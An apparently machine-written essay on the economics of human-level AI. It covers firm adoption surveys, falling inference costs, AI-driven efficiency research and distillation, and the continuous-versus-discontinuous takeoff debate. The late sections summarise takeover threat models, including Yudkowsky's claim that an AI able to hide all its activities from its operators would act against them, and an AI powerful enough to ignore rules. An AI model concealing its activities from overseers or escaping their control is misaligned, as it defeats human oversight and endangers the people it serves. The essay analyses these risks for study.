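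These delays spread adoption out when each firm has a different problem to solve, but a shared obstacle can make firms adopt at the same time. If all the employers in a profession are waiting for one regulator's approval, they can all start using the AI on the day it is granted. By then the AI may cost a hundredth of the wage, and the available chips may be able to run far more instances than they could at parity. The delay would then have prevented a deployment overhang at parity but created a larger one later.

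### How much AI firms use now

Published figures for the share of firms that use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The lowest come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of all sizes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, analyses that survey. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people in companies that are often much larger, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *The state of AI in 2026*. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, and who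 may be keener on new technology than most owners.

| Source | Who answered | Firms using AI | How deeply they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | American firms of all sizes | 18% | 57% of users have it in three or fewer business functions |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | Nearly 90% | 44% of users are expanding it across the organisation |
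| @IT | Executives of about 6,000 firms | 69% | The executives use it for about 1.5 hours a week |
| The Tribune | 2,473 alumni of the programme | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations |

Estimates of AI use also depend on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, which includes small jobs such as drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put use under the old question at 11% in late 2025, with firms weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32% under the new question, with similar weighting, for a period that began in November 2025. The change in wording probably explains most of the increase.

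Growth looks gradual under the new question. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it six months later. Such forecasts may be fairly reliable. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did (Federal Reserve, 2026).

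Larger companies are adopting AI agents faster. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% said it had raised their organisation's earnings, the same share as the year before.

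Firms have predicted AI's effect on their headcount less accurately than their use of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, and 39% expected it to in the year ahead. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country study said AI had not affected employment at their firms from 2023 to 2025, @IT reports.

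Only about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI, so cheaper AI alone probably wouldn't change much at most of the other firms. The companies that earned the most from AI were about three times as likely as the rest to say that costs limited their use of coding agents, though the sample included only 92 of these companies. Nearly three-quarters of them had redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that price becomes the main limit after a firm has prepared. If so, a fall in price would most quickly affect the firms that already use AI the most.

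### From tools to whole workers

AI that can do part of a job is often cheaper than the person who does it now, yet most firms have not reorganised around it. Cost parity is therefore not enough to make firms switch to such tools immediately. It is less clear how far this applies to a system that could replace a whole worker.

AI's limited ability may explain part of the adoption gap. Mertens and colleagues found that, over the period they studied, the best models could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about five minutes. If an AI gets a quarter of its longer tasks wrong, an employer who keeps people on those tasks isn't necessarily slow to adopt it.

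A firm might also need to reorganise less for an AI that can do a whole job than for a tool. To use a tool, a firm has to divide up a job, decide which parts to hand over and check what comes back. A system that could read the same documents as an employee, use the same software and ask colleagues the same questions could take over the job as it stands. It might also write the software that connects it to the firm's other systems. Coding agents already do some of this kind of work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because the agents let them build it themselves.

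Programming probably comes closest to an example of fast adoption. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study. In its earlier study of agents, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But programmers can often test an agent's work within minutes, their work is already on a computer, and many can build whatever connections they need. An AI accountant or nurse would have fewer of these advantages even if it were just as capable.

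The slow adoption of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that firms would take years to employ a capable and cheap AI worker. It is better evidence that they would move at very different speeds, with large firms and software teams well ahead. Competition could narrow the differences, since a firm whose rivals have cut their labour costs by 90% can't wait for long. Questions of liability and legal permission would remain, because they depend less on how good the AI is than on who is responsible for its mistakes. These questions matter least inside AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research without finding a customer for it.

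## Using scarce AI to lower its own cost

### When an expensive researcher pays for itself

An AI company can profit from using a system that is too expensive for any other employer. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computation in 2026. If half of that goes to serving customers, a discovery that makes serving them 1% cheaper saves $250 million a year, or about $4.8 million a week. If a human expert needs 400 hours to make the discovery, at $300 an hour, the work costs $120,000 and takes ten weeks. With an AI that costs ten times as much, the same work costs $1.2 million, but if the AI runs nonstop at five times human speed, it finishes in 80 hours. The company spends an extra $1.08 million and starts saving nine and a half weeks earlier, which is worth about $46 million.

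Most of the benefit comes from speed. If the AI also took ten weeks, the company would do better to hire the expert, unless it couldn't find one. The example also assumes that ten experts couldn't share the job and finish it in a week.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI probably cost more than people doing the same work. Anthropic tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computation. At $150 an hour, the two researchers' week would cost $12,000, so the agents cost 50% more and closed about four times as much of the gap. These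 are Anthropic's own figures. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

AI companies are spending more on their own agents. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much computing its median researcher uses on coding agents. That use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. That would pay for five hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, and OpenAI spends it on top of the researcher's salary. This is still far below ten times a wage, so we can't infer from it how many $3,000-an-hour AI researchers the company would run.

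### How the loop works

As AI researchers become cheaper to run, more of them can work on lowering the cost further. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 human-equivalents on 5% of its chips and sets them all to work on efficiency. After four months, they have halved the computation that each human-equivalent needs. The same chips can now run 2,000, which start working on the next halving. How long that takes depends on how much harder it is than the first.

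| Work needed for each new halving | Time for four halvings in a row | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Twice the one before | 4 months each | 16 months |
| Four times the one before | 4, 8, 16 and 32 months | 5 years |

Four halvings cut the cost 16-fold, for example from ten times a worker's wage to about 60% of it. In the first case, the loop speeds up until something else stops it. In the last case, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

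In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use figures for recent AI research that match the middle row. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, meaning that each year a model needs a third as much training computation to reach the same level of ability. Research effort has also roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort.

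However, research also needs people and chips for experiments, which the table leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each input matters in proportion to what companies spend on it. If AI workers make up a third of research spending, doubling their number raises total research effort by only about 26%. Under the middle row's assumption, four halvings would then take three years instead of 16 months.

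Experiments are probably the hardest input to replace, because testing an idea for a more efficient model usually requires training some models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. Running AI researchers takes some of the same chips. In the example, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 at the original cost would mean using half of the developer's chips to run them. After a tenfold fall in cost, 10,000 would need only 5%. AI researchers and experiments therefore compete most for chips at the start, when the developer has the most to gain from a faster fall in cost.

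Nobody knows how far extra researchers could make up for missing experiments. They might design smaller tests or avoid bad ideas, but they could also run out of useful work while waiting for results. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this from wages and chip prices was inconclusive.

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If the cost of a system would normally fall tenfold a year, it would go from ten times a human's wage to matching it in 12 months. If AI does 80% of the research ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast, and the cost matches the wage after three and a half months. That is close to Greenblatt's guess for the length of the scarce period. If AI speeds up only half of the research, reaching that point takes more than six months however fast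 that half becomes. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, as its agents produce more code than its staff can easily review.

The AI can also lower its own cost by improving training or chip design, but these improvements take longer because the developer has to train a new model or wait for a factory to make the new chips. If the AI is scarce for only a year or two, most of the savings would probably come from running the existing model more efficiently.

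Sales can't pay for many more chips while the AI costs more than the workers it would replace. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors fund most of AI companies' spending. A convincing demonstration might therefore bring in the money for chips long before the system has many customers.

### Putting expensive reasoning into a cheaper model

A scarce system can also lower its own cost without discovering a new algorithm, by producing training examples for a cheaper model. The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind.

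As Ord describes it, the program began with a neural network that looked at a board and gave two answers: how likely a skilled player was to choose each move, and how likely the current player was to win. DeepMind then improved it by repeating three steps:

1. The network played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search. Before each move, the search followed many possible continuations, calling on the network thousands of times to suggest moves and judge positions. This made the play much stronger and much more expensive, and Ord calls it amplification.
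2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred, and to bring its estimates of who would win closer to the results of the games. This is the distillation step. The improved network could now suggest better moves without searching.
3. The improved network went back into the search, which played better than before because it had better suggestions to work with, and so produced better examples for the next round.

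After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero, using search, was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get closer to the moves the search would choose.

With search, the final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

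Distillation made the player much weaker, but it still played at a professional level and needed thousands of times less computation per move. While AI is scarce, a company whose expensive system is well above human level could lose much of that ability in distillation and still have a cheap system that does a skilled person's job. If the expensive system only just reaches human level, any loss of ability would leave the cheap one below it.

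The company could still use the distilled model for part of the work. Suppose the expensive system uses 100,000 tokens per task, while the distilled model uses 1,000 and succeeds on 70% of tasks. If the company tries the distilled model first and sends its failures to the expensive system, the average task takes 31,000 tokens. This saves 69% of the tokens, compared with 99% if the distilled model could do every task. The saving depends on someone being able to recognise the failures cheaply.

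Developers could repeat the same steps with a language model, using long reasoning in place of the search. Each distilled version would then reason at length, starting from better first thoughts. Ord told the careers research and advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this might produce a new model every hour. He gave the literal procedure only about a 10% chance of working, but thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would.

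One reason for his doubt is that Go always has a winner, which gives a clear signal to train on. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests also provide one, but much office work doesn't. A company can't send a regulator 10,000 versions of an email to find the most persuasive. Skills learned through trial and reward have also tended to be narrow. When DeepMind used this method on about 50 Atari video games, it had to train a separate player for each game. Ord adds that the process might stall after a few rounds, or need a much larger model each time to hold what the last one had learned. With a larger model, each answer would use fewer tokens but each token would cost more, so the saving could disappear.

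Language models have learned to reach some answers with less reasoning. During 2025, the number of tokens OpenAI's models needed to reach the same FrontierMath score fell almost ninefold. Successful distillation would produce such a fall, but so could larger models or better training data. The fall is also weak evidence about an engineer's whole job, because FrontierMath problems have checkable answers, which Ord expects to be the easiest case.

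Ord also warned in the interview that the cost of an ability might stop falling while still too high for nearly all uses. The scarcity could then last until a breakthrough. His interviewer replied that human brains use far less energy than AI models, so AI should have plenty of room to improve. Ord agreed, but thought that such improvement might require a different kind of AI.

### What AI has achieved so far

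Anthropic gives each model it releases the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

This is close to the work that would make a scarce system cheaper. But Anthropic runs and reports the test itself, and it warns that the speedup depends on how much the original code could be improved. A 52-fold gain on inefficient code doesn't mean Claude could speed up the company's real training by the same factor.

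METR tried something similar on code that people had already improved many times. Volunteers compete to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and by 2026 they had made it 33 times faster. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that another 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reports that METR then gave each of six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 for the same problem. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for about a 4% improvement. The models made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, but AI doesn't seem to have been cheaper than human labor on this task.

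The two results are compatible if AI is good at finding the easy improvements and soon runs out of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. The first version of a human-level system would probably have many easy improvements left, since its developer would have tried to make it work before making it cheap. Its cost could fall quickly for a few months and then much more slowly.

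Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts". If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, for example, research can make it at most twice as efficient. The parts of the process that AI can't improve also come to make up most of the cost, just as the time people spend checking does when computation gets cheaper.

Even so, AI may be better at making models cheaper than at making them more capable. A developer can quickly check whether a faster program gives the same answers, but may need a large training run to find out whether a new model design is any good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most in areas such as optimising inference. An AI that does badly at original research could still shorten the period when AI is scarce.

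### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI research is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any more human researchers or training computation. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index makes research more productive by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

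Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. They add that research output rises by less than staff productivity, because research also needs computation.

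This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the reported 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computation had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher than 15%.

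In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the research gain per point to increase as models improve, so a value below the threshold today could exceed it in a year or two.

The loop doesn't have to sustain itself to end a period of scarcity, though. A burst of progress that made a system 100 times cheaper and then stopped would change who could afford it. Knowing that AI research will not accelerate forever therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether scarcity will last three months or three years.

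Anthropic's other reports describe AI doing much more of the research without a dramatic change in its pace. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic based this estimate on internal messages and documents. It also counted about 30,000 agent instances running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, but this count doesn't show that they do the work of 30,000 people.

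In July, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers and fell short of the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In September, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on the pace of its research was in line with current trends, and that the results of METR's outside tests were consistent with this assessment. Companies want to impress investors and reassure regulators, so neither the 26% nor the reassurance is neutral evidence. Both can be true if AI now does a lot of work that wasn't holding research back.

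Cheaper, weaker models are already doing part of the work of making AI more efficient, so the price trends of 2026 include some of their help. An expensive human-level AI researcher would strengthen this existing feedback loop. It would cause a sharp break in those trends only if it could do something the weaker models couldn't, such as choosing which experiments are worth the chips they use.

### What people outside the company see

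In the interview, Ord described scarcity ending gradually. An AI worker might cost $10,000 an hour at first, then $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with more customers able to afford it at each step. Someone might pay for a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the United Nations while it still cost $1 million an hour.

This requires the company to let other people use the expensive version. It might prefer to keep the chips for its own research, as in the example where a $1.2 million project brings forward $46 million of savings. It might also worry that competitors would train their own models on the system's answers. If the company waits until it has a cheaper version, the public gets the ability and the low price at the same time.

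The AI 2027 scenario describes an example of this. A fictional company called OpenBrain has a system called Agent-3 in March 2027 and uses it for its own research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable but ten times cheaper to run, and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. If Agent-3 had cost three times a worker's wage, Agent-3-mini would cost 30% of that wage. Only OpenBrain would have had a period when the AI was scarce. Other employers would never have seen the expensive version, so they would have had no chance to test it or reorganise around it.

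A company can hide a larger fall in cost if it waits longer or if its AI does more to speed up the fall. At the average rate in Epoch AI's study, 13-fold a year, a system's cost falls by about a quarter in six weeks and by a little more than half in four months. If the AI's research made costs fall three times as fast, the 13-fold fall would take four months.

Companies use some models internally before releasing them, but the known gaps are fairly short. OpenAI researchers' spending rose steeply in late July 2026, and Willison guesses that the rise began when they got access to the model that the company released as GPT-6 Astra in early September. Anthropic also reports a period of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

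Ord warned in 2025 that regulators might not know about the internal version either. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold for training computation, but by his account the Act requires oversight only when a company deploys the model. He recommended that companies be required to disclose the current abilities of their internal systems and their immediate plans for improving them.

Anthropic has since made some of this information public voluntarily, and it plans to keep publishing its measure of how much research Claude leads. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company will also give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. Evaluators with that access could warn a government that a cheap version was coming. A hospital or law firm would still have to wait for the release to learn how well the system did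 its work.

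## What this implies for continuous and discontinuous takeoff

### Four quantities that can jump

People who argue about whether takeoff will be continuous don't always say which quantity they have in mind. There are at least four candidates:

- the best capability, meaning the hardest work that any AI can do at any price
- the cost of a given capability
- the number of instances running
- the effect on the world, for example on output, employment or the pace of research.

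AI's best capability, its price, the number of running instances and its effect on the world can each change suddenly while the others stay close to their trends. If a developer unexpectedly gets a system that can do an engineer's whole job for $10,000 an hour, the best capability has jumped, but hardly anyone can afford to use it. If the developer cuts the system's price by 80%, the cost to customers falls suddenly while the system's abilities stay the same. The number of instances can jump if the developer stops a training run and uses the chips to serve customers. If a regulator approves AI for a whole profession, the effect on the world can change within weeks even if the technology hasn't improved.

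The researcher Tom Davidson separates capability takeoff, how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, from impact takeoff, how quickly AI's effect on some field grows. He measures capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, whether or not anyone uses it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that this will take roughly three years.

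Davidson also gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff that is continuous but lasts less than a year. Such a takeoff requires only a steep trend. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If AI that can do all tasks needs ten times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them, growth at that rate would close the gap in a year. Davidson guessed that it needs 10,000 times as much, which would take four years at the same rate, though he expected growth to speed up as AI took over some of the research.

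Davidson expected AI's impact to lag behind its abilities if AI does what its developers intend. He thought it might take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to nearly all of them, because firms adapt slowly, workers resist and people are wary of handing over decisions. But he also described how the impact could come suddenly if a developer kept its best systems for research and started selling them only when the research slowed down. Customers would then get several years of progress at once.

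High inference costs delay the impact of human-level AI for as long as the price keeps customers away. What happens when the price falls depends partly on what those customers were using in the meantime.

### Why a slightly worse system should come first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known argument for gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it as an update of an earlier argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. Weaker AI would therefore already have transformed the economy by the time the best system arrived. He still gives fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

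Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the second premise is wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) go through the essay's claims and then debate them online.

Some people expect a jump because today's AI takes years to deploy, while a very capable system could deploy itself. Christiano replies that the AI systems in between will take an intermediate length of time. If a firm takes three years to deploy one generation, it might take one year to deploy the next and four months to deploy the one after that.

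Some people expect a jump because whoever trains the first powerful system can immediately run a vast number of copies. Christiano replies that someone else could have trained a slightly worse system earlier. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

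AI Impacts makes a similar reply, using an audio player as an example. A company that writes a better player can put it on millions of computers almost for free, but each copy replaces a slightly inferior player. People already have something that works, so many are in no hurry to switch. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying can amplify an existing discontinuity but can hardly create one.

### The same argument about cost

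The argument also applies to cost. Human-level AI is costly before it is cheap, and by the time the costly version exists, there is probably cheap AI that is somewhat weaker. An employer who eventually buys the cheap human-level system would be replacing a mix of people and weaker AI.

If an engineer costs $100 an hour and a weak model can do 80% of the engineer's tasks for $5, engineers can do the rest for $20, and the employer pays $25 for work that used to cost $100. Human-level AI then becomes available at half the engineer's wage. Using it for everything would cost $50, twice what the employer already pays, but using it only for the last 20% would cost $10 and bring the total down to $15. Without the weak model, the employer would have moved all the work to human-level AI and cut the bill from $100 to $50.

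The last 20% may matter more than its share of the bill, though. With the weak model's help, 100 engineers can do the work of 500, but the firm still has to find 100 engineers. Once AI can do their part too, the firm can expand as far as its budget and the supply of chips allow. Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by the time they leave a process completely. That seems plausible if their share shrinks from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, but less so if AI can't do the last task at all until a new model suddenly can.

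In the 2021 debate, Christiano proposed measuring AI progress in general by how much the computation needed for a task falls. He said that people can do almost any task at first with a lot of computation, and with less as the technology improves. Yudkowsky answered that this "would be a cool thing to measure" but that he didn't see its relevance to anything important. Epoch AI and others have since measured something close to it. Its importance depends on which of Yudkowsky's objections still apply when cost is what changes.

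### Yudkowsky's objections

His main complaint is that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

This is a serious objection to expecting a gradual approach to the first human-level system, which might be far more useful than the previous year's best system even if the two share nearly all their code. It is a much weaker objection to expecting gradual change afterwards, because an expensive human-level system already has every ingredient. It can do what the cheap version will do, so people can find out what the ability is good for if the developer lets them use the system.

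Christiano explained the chimpanzees differently, arguing that evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make early AI useful. If general intelligence is very helpful, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it sooner. Yudkowsky replied that a small evolutionary change to a chimpanzee-like brain suddenly made it good at almost everything, so such changes must exist. An AI company might find one too and, unlike evolution, could then make the working brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many GPUs.

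This may be their most important disagreement for the cost question. If developers can reach general ability early by using a lot of computation, the first human-level system will probably be expensive and scarce. If general ability depends on an insight that no amount of computation can replace, the first system might be cheap from the start. Since 2024, developers have repeatedly improved results in mathematics and programming by using more computation at inference, which favours Christiano's view in those areas. The plateaus Ord describes are a reason to doubt that this will work for everything.

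Yudkowsky also argued that small improvements can cross thresholds. He thought an AI that could hide 95% of its activities from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything would act. If one copy is enough to do the damage, it hardly matters whether it costs $10 or $10,000 an hour to run. A period when copies are scarce gives more protection against dangers that need large numbers of them, such as Karnofsky's army of human-level systems.

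His threshold for self-improvement comes from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons. If an average of 0.999 of these split another atom, the chain reaction dies out, but if 1.001 do, it keeps growing. AI that lowers its own cost could have a similar threshold, above which each round of savings pays for a larger one.

How abrupt this would look depends on the length of a round. At a factor of 1.001, a process needs about 693 rounds to double. Neutrons can complete that many within minutes, but if a round of research takes a week, 693 rounds take more than 13 years. At a factor of 2 and one round a month, the process grows a thousandfold in ten months. Christiano also expected acceleration, with AI doubling the speed of research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. The objection therefore still holds, but a threshold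 alone doesn't make the change sudden.

The strongest remaining objection is that bureaucracy can delay deployment. Yudkowsky noted that designing a vaccine could take a day, while getting permission to sell it takes years. He imagined a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but whose AI ended the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. In his view, world output could stay on its usual path until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. A lower price doesn't remove such barriers, so regulatory delays could still create an overhang long after parity.

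Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was "very likely" if people refused to use AI to accelerate AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. A high price also keeps people from using AI, but it usually falls in stages, while a ban can end in a day.

### How large a jump counts

A step counts as at least a moderate discontinuity if it brings ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts examined 38 trends across 21 cases of technologies that might have had such a step. It found steps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends and of at least 100 years in 15. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. These figures exaggerate how common such steps are, because the researchers chose cases where they suspected one. AI Impacts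 regards large discontinuities as rare in technology generally.

Cost is an odd quantity to judge by this standard because it has been falling so fast. The table compares a hypothetical overnight hundredfold fall with three estimates of the trend.

| Usual fall in a year | Years of progress in a hundredfold fall | Fall needed for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 9 | 165-fold |
| 4-fold (Genewein and colleagues) | 3.3 | 1 million-fold |
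| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 1.8 | 140 billion-fold |

At Roodman and Bye's rate, almost no fall in the cost of AI could be discontinuous in this sense, however disruptive it was. The test measures how surprised someone who had been following the trend should be, which doesn't establish whether a hospital or a government could cope with the fall.

The number of human-level instances is a poor measure of discontinuity because it is zero until the first system arrives, so even one instance is infinitely far above the trend. AI Impacts sets such cases aside and looks for a broader quantity that already existed, such as the total work that people and machines do in an occupation.

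Christiano described what happens to that total when a fast-growing quantity overtakes a slow one. If an occupation has 10 million people and AI equivalent to another 25,000, and the AI grows 20-fold a year, then after one year the AI does the work of 500,000 people and total output has risen by about 5%. After two years it does the work of 10 million, and output has risen by 90% in the second year alone. The AI's growth was continuous, at the same rate in both years, but people in the occupation would have good reason to remember the second year as the one when everything changed.

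In a true jump, by contrast, AI equivalent to 800,000 workers might start work in this occupation in a single week, raising output by 8%. If output normally grows 3% a year, that is between two and three years of growth. Matching ten years of growth would take AI equivalent to about 3.5 million workers starting at once.

AI Impacts also considers whether a smooth improvement could become a jump in value when it crosses a threshold. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, with a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious leap per dollar.

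The first human-level AI could be like the expensive gun, because developers have a strong incentive to reach human level early, even at a cost that uses up most of the benefit. The gun example doesn't cover what happens when the price falls. If the price falls gradually, so does the barrier to using the system. If it falls all at once, buyers could get the jump in value that the high price had prevented.

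The value of AI might jump when it reaches human level, since AI slightly better than a worker could be worth much more to an employer than AI slightly worse. AI Impacts doubts this because people differ in skill and AI's advantage varies by task. The date of parity varied similarly in the economy with unequal wages.

### When a fall in cost puts many instances to work at once

A fall in cost will cause a jump in the number of instances only if four conditions hold together. The cost must fall well below its trend, the developer must be able to divert chips to the system quickly, and enough employers must be ready to use it. There must also be no cheap system, nearly as good, already doing the work.

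Suppose an AI system costs three times a worker's wage per human-equivalent, and its developer runs 10,000 human-equivalents on 5% of its chips. The developer then finds a way to run the system on a tenth of the computation, which lowers the cost to 30% of the wage, and assigns half of its chips to the system. Those chips could run a million human-equivalents, and employers are ready to use 400,000 of them in the first month. The table changes one condition at a time.

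| Case | Human-equivalents running after a month |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 400,000 |
| The cost falls at the usual rate of 13-fold a year | 12,000 |
| The system stays on 5% of the chips | 100,000 |
| Only a tenth as many employers are ready | 40,000 |
| A cheap system already does three-quarters of the work | 100,000 |

When the cost falls at the usual rate, the system still costs 2.4 times the wage after a month, so the developer has little reason to give it more chips. In the last case, employers want the new system only for the quarter of the work that the old one can't do.

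The fall in prices also has to come from each AI worker needing less computation, not just from a smaller markup. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs alone fall fourfold each year, so their estimate is a better guide here than the faster fall in prices.

Some of the conditions work against each other. For example, keeping the expensive version secret means the public sees a larger fall in cost, but it also leaves few employers ready to use the AI. The change might be most sudden if firms have already connected a weaker model to their software and can replace it in a day with a much better one. But the weaker model would already be doing some of the work, so the number of instances might barely change while their ability jumped.

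The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Developers in 2026 sell models at many prices, and a cheaper model can often do much of what the best one does, so an employer already using the cheaper model gains less from the best one.

In some jobs, though, a system that is nearly as good isn't worth much. A model that makes a serious mistake every day may need a person watching it, while one that makes a serious mistake every year may not. For such jobs, the weaker system could be cheap and widely available but still no real substitute for the stronger one. A jump is most likely in these jobs when the AI is also easy to connect to a company's computers and its developer has kept the expensive version to itself. Research inside AI companies meets some of these conditions, except that the company's own staff would know about the expensive version.

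### Superhuman AI while human-level AI is cheap

A gradual fall in cost would smooth the arrival of human-level AI, but more capable systems may arrive at the same time. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* points out that once AI as good as top experts is abundant, developers might also have substantially superhuman AI that is still scarce. Greenblatt thought this could create additional risks.

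The same chips could run both ordinary human-level systems and a smaller number of more capable ones. When a human-level system costs a tenth of an expert's wage, someone willing to pay ten times the wage can give it 100 times as much computation. By Ord's rule of thumb, this is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training, though the gains might level off much sooner. A developer with enough chips for 2 million human-equivalents could use 1% of them to run 200 of the more capable systems and the rest to run 1.98 million ordinary ones.

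A period when human-level AI is scarce would give officials and employers practice with AI that works like a skilled person, but they would learn less about AI that can outthink one. If expensive AI did little harm for a year, they might even wrongly conclude that the next expensive AI is safe. Scarcity also offers little protection if 200 superhuman systems can do things that no number of human-level ones could.

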